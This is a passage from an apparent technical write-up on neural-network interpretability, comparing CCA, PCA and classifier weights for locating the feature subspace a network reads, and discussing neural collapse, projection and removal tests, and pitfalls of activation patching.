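Lewis and colleagues also tested models trained with CLIP, a method that learns to match images with their captions. They paired a ViT-B (512 features) with a ViT-L (768 features). CCA improved the ViT-B's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and from 94.8% to 98.1% on handwritten digits. But on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, CCA reduced the ViT-B's accuracy from 86.3% to 55.2% and the ViT-L's from 89.3% to 58.5%.

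They attribute the failure to class imbalance, because Caltech-101 was the only dataset they tested in which some classes have far more images than others. They think the common classes dominate the estimated covariances and obscure the structure the models share. To check this, they trained on subsets of Caltech-101 with different degrees of imbalance. Accuracy with CCA fell steadily as the imbalance grew.

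This is good evidence that imbalance contributes, but the proposed mechanism cannot be right for the ViT-B. CCA kept all 512 of the model's dimensions, so it could not have discarded any structure, however poorly it estimated the covariances. As with the gains on ImageNet, the change must come from whitening and its effect on training.

The PCA result is further evidence that training was sensitive to how the features were presented. PCA also kept all 512 dimensions of the ViT-B features, yet accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 86.3% to 91.6%. If PCA only centred and rotated the features, the best possible classifier was again unchanged, and the rotation should not have affected accuracy. In that case, subtracting the mean probably caused the improvement.

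A shortage of images may also explain the failure. Wadia and colleagues found that whitening does more harm when the number of examples is not much larger than the number of features. Whitening scales directions that are mostly noise to the same variance as directions that contain signal, so a classifier learns both at the same rate. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues saw this in simulations with 1,000 examples, where performance was poor when the number of noise features was close to the number of examples, because the classifier could use the inflated noise to fit the training labels.

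Small sample size is probably not the whole explanation, because CCA slightly improved the ViT-B's accuracy on Oxford-IIIT Pets, from 86.4% to 86.8%, and that dataset is also small. But Pets has only 37 roughly balanced classes, so its rarest class has more images than many classes in Caltech-101. Imbalance and small sample size may therefore combine to cause the problem, with whitening doing the most damage to classes with few examples.

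The experiment with unbalanced subsets can separate the effect of class imbalance from the effect of having fewer images only if every subset had the same total number of images. One could hold the total fixed and vary the imbalance, then keep the classes balanced and vary the total. Comparing training and validation accuracy would show whether the classifier had fitted noise. If it had, adding a ridge constant to the covariance matrix before whitening should restore much of the lost accuracy.

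## Could PCA or the weight matrix find the same subspace?

Anyone with a trained classifier's weights can compute the read subspace without any data by subtracting the average class weight vector from each of the K rows of the weight matrix and taking the singular value decomposition of the result. The right singular vectors with nonzero singular values, at most K−1 of them, are perpendicular and span the read subspace. Orthogonally projecting the features onto this subspace leaves every difference between logits unchanged for any input, so these directions pass the projection test by construction.

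### Why the average has to go

*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the average class weight vector depends on the training method. This vector only shifts all logits by the same amount. For a single training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to wᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities and the labels each add up to one, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the sum of the class weight vectors is therefore changed only by weight decay, which shrinks it exponentially. This would explain why Zöngür and colleagues found the common direction to be the weakest one that still affects the logits.

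Adam, another common training method, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the updates no longer add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues trained a small ResNet on images of clothing and measured the squared length of the sum, divided by K. It ended at 0.0002 with SGD, 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Without the subtraction, the decomposition of an AdamW network's weights could therefore rank a direction highly even though it has no effect on the prediction.

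### What CCA adds

The weight matrix describes only one network, and the neurons in one network do not correspond to those in another. CCA matches directions between two networks and measures how strongly each pair correlates. Neither network's weight matrix shows these matches or correlations.

To measure only how well two networks agree along their class directions, it is simpler to apply CCA to their logits after subtracting each input's mean logit. For ten classes, each network then has nine independent variables instead of 64 features. With 10,000 examples, this lowers the largest correlation expected by chance from 0.16 to 0.06. But the logits leave out everything else the networks share, so Moreau and colleagues needed the full features to test whether the class directions are the ones the networks share most strongly.

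CCA is also an option when the weights are unavailable. When they are available, CCA is a less direct and less exact way to find the read subspace than using the weight matrix.

### The directions with the most variance

PCA needs only the network's own features. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, applied it to the 512 penultimate features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They then fitted a logistic regression, which is a new linear classifier, to different sets of principal components:

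| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% |
| The first 9 | 94.1% |
| The other 503 | 20.5% |

The paper calls the choice of nine components arbitrary, but nine is K−1 for K = 10 classes. Accuracy with the other 503 components is slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. As in the retraining tests, the new classifier may have missed some of the class information in these components because their variance is low.

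Moreau and colleagues projected the features onto their top principal components and tested the original classification layer on the result. On both CIFAR-10 and SHL, performance reached its maximum when the number of components equaled the number of classes. They conclude that the components with the most variance are the class directions.

For these networks, PCA found the subspace without labels or a second network. It did better than CCA across sensors, which needed more directions than there were classes. PCA succeeds if the class directions have more variance than all the others, whereas CCA needs them to be more strongly shared.

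### Neural collapse

Training often gives the class directions the most variance, and neural collapse is the extreme case. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after training 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets. Every class had the same number of examples, and training continued long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images.

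The features of each class gathered more and more tightly around their mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approached equal lengths, and the angle between each pair approached the same value, about 96° for ten classes. The class weight vectors became proportional to these centred means. As a result, the networks increasingly assigned inputs to the class with the nearest mean.

In the limit, all the methods find the same subspace. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the K centred class means. If every feature vector equals its class mean, the covariance matrix of the features is

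C₁ = MMᵀ/K

The columns of M sum to zero, so they span at most K−1 dimensions, and the features do not vary in any other direction. PCA can therefore find only this subspace. The same is true of CCA with labels, which is discriminant analysis, and of CCA with another collapsed network, because the class determines all the features in both networks.

For the weights, Papyan and colleagues use a formula that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. If training minimises the squared error for fixed features, the best weight matrix is

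W = MᵀC₁⁺/K

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions it does not set to zero. Inserting the covariance matrix gives W = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁺ = M⁺. The rows of M⁺ span the same subspace as the class means, even if the means are at unequal angles. Equal lengths and angles are needed only for each class weight vector to be proportional to its own class mean. Papyan and colleagues prove that the weights and means also align under cross-entropy when the collapse is complete.

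### Approaching the limit

Before the limit, the methods can give quite different directions. In the two-feature example used earlier for labels, h₂ helps only by cancelling noise in h₁. The table shows how the directions for this example change as the variances and the covariance within each class shrink by the same factor. Angles are measured from the h₁ axis, and the penalised classifier adds 0.1 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as in ridge regularisation.

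| Variance within each class | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the first principal component | 41° | 16° | 2° |
| Angle of the discriminant direction | −39° | −39° | −39° |
| Angle of the penalised classifier's weights | −36° | −22° | −4° |
| Correlation between the first two methods' values | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with the principal component | 61% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the discriminant direction | 80% | 99.6% | 100% |

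The discriminant direction always subtracts 0.8h₂, however little noise remains. In the last column, h₂ hardly varies, so its weight has little effect and the two methods give nearly the same values, even though their weight vectors are 41° apart. This is another reason to compare the values over the data rather than the raw weights. A penalty on large weights removes the unnecessary weight on h₂, which aligns the classifier's direction with PCA's.

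### How far collapse goes in practice

Complete collapse is hard to reach. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured collapse by dividing the total variance within classes by the total variance between class means. With cross-entropy and Adam, this ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, even though the network classified every training example correctly from epoch 10. Rupa switched to a squared-error loss after 200 epochs to bring most networks below 0.01.

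PCA does not need such a low ratio. If nine class directions share the variance between classes equally, each holds 11% of it. Even if all the variance within classes lay along a single unrelated direction, that direction would hold only 7.6% and rank below the class directions. So PCA can succeed on CIFAR-10 without complete collapse.

Larger tasks are less favourable. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, compare the spread of each class with the length of its mean feature vector. The spread averages about 33% of that length on ImageNet, but only 0.075% in a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits with the same settings. They attribute the larger spread to the difficulty of the task, early stopping and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Papyan and colleagues used no augmentation, and their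 ResNet for ImageNet reached only 64.5% test accuracy.

Collapse usually begins when a network classifies all its training data correctly, and *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) adds that strong augmentation often prevents the network from reaching that point. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove that, for a three-layer network, the remaining loss and the size of its gradient control how close the features are to collapse. If training stops while either is still large, the theorem no longer guarantees that the classes are compact.

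Fine-tuned networks may not collapse either. Hill and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 on two image tasks and BERT on two language tasks. After the first few epochs, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation stayed roughly constant, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. These tasks have only two or three classes, so the read subspace has one or two dimensions. To find it, PCA would have to rank those dimensions ahead of all others, including any that represent the background in the Waterbirds images.

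### Collapsed features with misaligned weights

The parts of neural collapse do not always occur together. In the best AdamW run that Zhao and colleagues report, the features were as tightly clustered as with any other method, but the weights did not align well with the class means. The distance between the weight matrix and the matrix of class means, each scaled to length one, was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for SGD and 0.17 for Adam. Unrelated matrices would be about 1.4 apart.

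Much of this misalignment may be harmless. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry and trains only the classification layer, on fully collapsed features. With three classes, the class weight vectors converge to multiples of

(1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1)

The three class weight vectors add up to (−1, −1, −1) instead of zero, so they do not match the centred class means, which are proportional to (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). But the first two weight vectors differ by (2, −2, 0), and the corresponding means differ by (3, −3, 0). The other differences are proportional in the same way, so the subspace the network uses for classification is exactly the one that PCA finds. Subtracting the average class weight vector before measuring the alignment could show whether the same is true of real networks trained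 with AdamW.

### When the methods disagree

PCA can miss rare classes, as SVCCA's variance cut can, because they add little variance. If a class makes up a share π of the data and its mean lies at a distance d from the mean of everything else, it contributes π(1 − π)d² to the variance along the line between the two means. This is 0.09d² for a class with 10% of the examples and about 0.001d² for one with 0.1%.

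Class imbalance can also change the read subspace itself. The gradient pulls each class weight vector towards the features of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* that the push dominates for rare classes because nearly all examples belong to other classes. Two rare classes receive almost the same push, so their weight vectors can become nearly or exactly equal.

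The read subspace then loses a dimension, and the network can no longer tell the two classes apart. The weight matrix correctly shows this loss. CCA with labels could still find a direction that separates the classes if the features contain one.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the class weight vectors before training and keeping them fixed, so the read subspace is known in advance. They choose the vectors at random, with equal lengths and equal angles between every pair. They prove, for a simplified model in which the features can be any vectors up to a fixed length, that the best features align with these weights even if the classes are unbalanced.

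A direction unrelated to the class can rank highly in PCA but not in CCA, or the reverse. If a phone's orientation caused large changes in the features of an accelerometer network but none in those of a magnetometer network, only PCA would rank the orientation direction highly. Only CCA would overrate an unrelated direction that both networks share but that has little variance.

Self-supervised models have no classification layer to take weights from, and their training does not require class differences to be the largest source of variance. Contrastive training, which brings matching items together and pushes others apart, can also preserve variation within classes. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained this way on far more species than it has features (768). After extensive training, the model still represented differences in appearance within a species, in directions perpendicular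 to the differences between species. A linear classifier for species could ignore those directions, but someone studying variation within a species would need them.

PCA can still be useful for compression without complete collapse, as it was for ViT-B in the experiments of Lewis and colleagues.

### What the unread directions are good for

The components that barely help to classify CIFAR-10 images are very good at detecting images of a different kind. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from a mean, relative to the usual variation in each direction:

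distance² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the input's deviation along the i-th principal component and λᵢ is the variance of that component in the training data. A deviation of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the sum if the variance is 1, but 25 if the variance is 0.0001. Small but unusual deviations in low-variance directions can therefore dominate the sum.

The researchers used this distance to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. They measured how well it worked by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen familiar one. When they measured distance from the overall mean, the AUROC was 93.9% with all 512 components and also with only components 10 to 512.

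The standard version of the method subtracts the class means before computing the components, then measures the distance to the nearest class mean. Its AUROC was 94.1% with components 10 to 512 and 88.1% with the first nine. These nine are the directions of greatest variation within classes, so the 88.1% does not measure how well the read subspace detects unfamiliar images.

ODIN, a detector based on the softmax probabilities, depends only on the read subspace when it leaves the input image unchanged. The standard version alters the image slightly before scoring it. For another CIFAR-10 network, again tested on house numbers, ODIN reached 95.5% and a refined version of the distance from the overall mean reached 97.7%. Combining them gave 99.4%, which suggests that they detect different signs of unfamiliarity.

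Adding ODIN can make detection worse. In one test with a CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4% when the researchers tuned the detectors on house numbers and then applied them to photographs of scenes.

Discarding everything outside the read subspace therefore saves space at the cost of information that a monitoring system might need.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What its top directions mean | When they span the read subspace |
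|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | Weights of the classification layer | They can change the network's probabilities | Always, after subtracting the average class weight vector |
| CCA with the network's own logits | Features and logits | They reproduce differences between logits | Always, after subtracting each input's mean logit, if there are enough varied examples |
| PCA | Features | They have the most variance | If class directions vary more than all others |
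| CCA with labels | Features and labels | A linear layer could use them to predict the class | If the network's own layer is close to the best linear one |
| CCA with another network | Both networks' features for the same examples | The two networks share them most strongly | If class directions are more strongly shared than all others |

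## Do the projection tests show that the network uses these directions?

Saying that a network uses certain directions is a causal claim that changing the features along them would change the output. For canonical directions, such a change alters one canonical variate yᵢ and holds the others fixed. If the difference between two logits is c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …, plus a constant, then raising yᵢ by t changes the difference by cᵢt.

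### Keeping directions and removing them

A set of directions is sufficient if the network still performs well when we keep only those directions, and necessary if performance falls when we remove them and keep everything else. In the tests of Moreau and colleagues, the curve for the most correlated directions is evidence about whether those directions are sufficient. The curve for the least correlated directions is evidence about whether the most correlated ones are necessary, because keeping the bottom of the ranking removes the top. The curves for random directions and neurons are controls that show how well a network performs with the same number of directions chosen without the ranking.

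The evidence that the network depends on these directions is coarser. The smallest removal the researchers tested was the top half of the directions, 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for SHL. The network depends on something in that half, but these curves alone do not show that it depends on the top ten for CIFAR-10 or the top eight for SHL. Removing only the top ten for CIFAR-10 and keeping the other 54 would test this directly.

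The sufficiency result partly makes up for this. If the top ten variates reproduced every logit difference almost exactly, the remaining terms would be close to zero, and removing the ten would leave nearly the same scores for every input. But the researchers measured accuracy, which is weaker evidence than matching logits.

Directions can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two neurons both follow the class almost perfectly and the classification layer gives them equal weight. Either neuron alone is then sufficient, so neither is necessary. Canonical variates cannot duplicate each other like this because they are uncorrelated.

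### Why the last layer is a special case

Only a linear map and a softmax follow the penultimate features, so we can calculate the effect of any change exactly. Adding a vector δ to the features multiplies the odds of class i against class j by

exp((wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ)

This is true for every input and any size of δ, so the projection test is needed only to check whether the canonical directions span the read subspace.

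The conclusion applies to the subspace as a whole, not to individual directions within it. Suppose a logit difference equals y₁ + y₂. We could describe the same plane with u = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and v = (y₁ − y₂)/√2, and the difference would then be √2u, which depends on one variate instead of two. When two canonical correlations are nearly equal, CCA may return either pair, so we would need further evidence to call one canonical vector "the walking direction".

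The test also does not show how earlier layers compute the features, because everything that affects the prediction has to pass through the last layer, wherever the network computes it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, pushing a language model's activations along a direction close to its output controls whether the model begins to refuse a question. The paper concludes that the direction locates where the model writes this decision, not the earlier circuitry that computes it.

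Finally, accuracy can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. If a projection reduces the logit difference between two classes from 4 to 2, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy loss is seven times as large.

### Removing a property from BERT

The projection tests check whether a network uses particular directions, but one can also test whether it needs a particular kind of information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove a property from the final features until a linear classifier could predict that property at most one percentage point more accurately than always choosing the most common label. They then passed the remaining features to BERT's unchanged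 word-prediction layer.

Removing many directions does damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because the model could see the words it had to predict. The table shows how accuracy changed:

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Property predicted from original features | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
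|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear classifier could detect phrase boundaries with much higher accuracy than the roughly 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT's predictions also barely changed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01 between those before and after the removal. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between how well a classifier could detect a property and how much removing it affected BERT's predictions was only 0.09, so a network does not necessarily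 use information that is easy to decode.

The controls also weaken one of the positive results. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. When the researchers hid each word from BERT before having it predict the word, as in its original training, each removal left accuracy at 4.7%. This experiment provides little evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations, because hardly any features remained.

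As a further control, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels for the removed property to the remaining features and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech. This suggests that the missing property, rather than something removed along with it, caused most of the drop in accuracy.

A property can also matter in an earlier layer and no longer be needed at the end. When the words were hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7 of BERT's 12. Later layers can also restore removed information. When the words were visible and the researchers removed information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, classifiers applied to later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

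The same kind of removal could show whether the speech models described earlier use the phone information that CCA found in their features.

### Removing a direction without removing the information

Researchers often remove only the single direction that a classifier found. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* why this cannot establish whether a network needs the information. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to track how deeply brackets were nested. Removing one direction from its first layer reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third, but a new linear classifier could still predict the depth perfectly from the remaining features.

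The opposite error is also possible if a test removes too few directions. One test used a version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, that had learned to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones. Removing one direction reduced its accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing all the directions from which a linear classifier could read the answer eliminated almost all of its accuracy. On average, removing all such directions reduced the accuracy of the two main pretrained models by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size.

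Jiang's criticism applies to claims about information. It does not affect the projection test with the original classification layer, because that test concerns only the directions the layer uses.

### A direction that seems to carry the signal

Removal is not the only way to test a direction. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input and replace part of its internal state with the value from another input. For a single direction v of length one, the patched features are

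h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h comes from the original input and h′ from the other. If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the network uses v to carry the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Their toy network turns a number x into three features, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. The second feature, h₂, is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero, so the network gets x from h₃ alone.

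The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the unread feature with the dormant one. If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, patching along this direction changes the features from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the whole input gives the same output, although the patch doesn't change the third feature. The patch has this effect because the inputs differ in the unread feature, and patching along the combined direction uses that difference to change the dormant feature.

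The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. To choose the right name, it uses the order in which the names first appeared. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes this order. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended.

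They did this in an MLP (a block of neurons) that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and above that the wrong one tends to be more likely.

| What was patched | MLP | Residual stream |
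|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its unread part | 14% | 128% |

For the residual stream, the unread part is the part that three attention heads important for this task do not read. Removing the unread part from the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

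### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that features naturally vary along directions that the next layer does not read, so even a faithful direction can have a large unread part. For example, the third feature of the toy network, (0, 0, 1), clearly carries the signal. It splits into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the read part produces 20% of the original effect, so the third feature would also count as illusory.

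This calculation depends on the length of the read part, which is only 0.45. If we rescale the read part to length one, as the patching formula requires, patching along it produces the full effect. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network has only one output, so the read part of any direction is parallel to (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line always has the full effect. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the read parts of two directions can differ there.

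Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements. The MLP direction changed the model's preference by 47% but reversed only 4.2% of its predictions, which they regard as a failure to find relevant structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference between the two logits but has no practical effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together reverse the prediction.

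The two groups largely agree on the facts. Wu and colleagues reproduced the strong result in the residual stream and the weak one in the MLP. They would consider a well-supported case of the effect interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable when studying what a network can be made to do. But to show that a network uses a direction on ordinary inputs, the effect must also occur without the intervention, and the result of patching the whole MLP suggests that this one does not.

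### Can this happen in a last-layer projection?

In the earlier example with two features, the classification layer used only h₁. Keeping the canonical variate h₁ − 0.8h₂ raised accuracy from 69% to 80% because the projection transferred information from h₂ into h₁. Some of the accuracy that remains after a projection could therefore come from class information that the original network did not use.

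A projection onto canonical directions is still less risky than a patch along an arbitrary direction. It leaves some canonical variates unchanged and sets the rest to their means. The earlier formula for lost variance shows that this can only reduce the variance of a logit difference.

An orthogonal projection in the original coordinates can increase the variance of a feature that the layer reads. Suppose the layer reads only one of two uncorrelated features, which has variance 1, and the other has variance 100. Projecting onto the diagonal replaces each feature with their average, which has a variance of about 25. This may have added noise to the random subspaces that Moreau and colleagues used as a control. The effect was probably small, because randomly chosen neurons, which do not mix directions, did about as well as the random subspaces with the original layer.

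The same formula can settle this question at the last layer. If the projection removes almost no variance from any logit difference, information the network does not read can have contributed little. If it removes a large share, something else must explain the preserved accuracy.

### Directions trained to have a large effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that patching can exaggerate effects even just before a language model's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching learned directions with patching the whole final state, which has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Their experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

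Patching a direction trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective in DAS, almost always changed the output more than patching the whole state. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When the direction was instead trained to match the effect of patching the whole state, its effect was typically within 3% of the whole-state effect. The excess therefore came mainly from the training objective.

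The explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the direction that determines the output. Patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, while patching a direction d of length one changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

Setting d parallel to w gives exactly w·Δ. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between w and Δ. If θ is the angle between them, this effect is larger than that of the whole state by a factor of

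½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80°, which gives a factor of 3.3. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the factor is 2.1. Patching the halfway direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 would produce an output of 9.3, while replacing the whole input produces 5.

CCA has an advantage in the projection test because it chooses directions from the recorded features and the second view, without measuring the effect of any intervention. The test therefore checks these directions against a quantity that CCA did not optimise. CCA can still find the wrong directions, but its objective does not favour those that exaggerate the effect.

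### Features that no input produces

An intervention can also create features unlike any that the network normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such differences with three common methods, including a version of DAS. The paper describes a difference as harmless if later computations ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. Whether a difference is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that does not affect the output can still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate layer.

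At the last layer, unusual features are not a problem for calculating the output, since the formula for the odds holds for any features. Earlier layers are different because nonlinear layers follow them. Suppose two canonical variates always lie on a circle of radius √2. They are uncorrelated and each has variance one, as CCA requires. A later unit computes

max(0, 1 − |y₁| − |y₂|)

This is zero everywhere on the circle. If we project out the second variate by setting it to its mean of zero, the unit becomes active whenever y₁ is between −1 and 1, which holds for half of the inputs if they are spread evenly around the circle. Performance could then fall because the projection has activated this unit, even if the network never uses the second variate.

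### What a test in earlier layers would need

One way to reduce this problem is to exchange canonical variates between real inputs instead of setting them to their means. Let P be the projection onto the top canonical directions. For two inputs of different classes, we can replace only the top variates of one with those of the other:

h + P(h′ − h)

If the directions are sufficient, replacing the first input's variates along them with the second input's should make the network produce the second input's output. Replacing all the other variates instead should leave the first input's output nearly unchanged. At the last layer, the effects of these two replacements on any logit difference add up exactly to the effect of replacing all the features. In earlier layers they may not, and the discrepancy would show how strongly the two groups of variates interact.

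Mixed features can still be unnatural. Grant and colleagues give the example of a class whose features fill a disc, where combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can produce a point outside it. A good test should therefore measure how far the patched features lie from natural ones and compare this with the usual distance between two samples of natural features.

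Interactions between parts of a network are another difficulty. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses a class of cubic models with affine connections between the patched sites. Patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of this class's dimensions when there are two sites, or 71% when there are five. An experiment on an earlier layer therefore needs to patch sites together as well as separately.

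The size of an effect also needs a reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing it with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with another part of the layer. In six small language models, patching directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at about 90% of the places tested. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess over the whole-state effect, but only 10% of the whole-state effect itself. Patching the learned directions had apparently changed which words the models attended to.

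Controls should match the intervention in size as well as in the number of directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang compares each direction with random ones that have similar variance. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random directions of equal length to test a direction that switches a model from English to Chinese. Adding the language direction made 99% of the characters Chinese, compared with 3% for a random direction. Removing it from a late layer during Chinese generation reduced the share from 89% to 18%, but removing it from early and middle layers had little effect. The paper does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary for choosing the language.

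A direction that a linear classifier finds easily may not give such strong control. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tests directions associated with empathy by adding them and by removing one of them from every layer, using random directions for comparison. At best, these interventions only partially changed automated empathy scores.

For CCA, the next step would be to fit the canonical vectors in an earlier layer on one set of inputs and exchange the variates on another, comparing the full output probabilities as well as accuracy. Such a layer has no fixed limit of K−1 useful directions, so one would have to choose the number to keep using separate tuning data. After removing the top directions, one should also train new classifiers on that layer and the later ones. If these classifiers can still recover the class information, a small drop in performance does not show that the network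 does not need that information.
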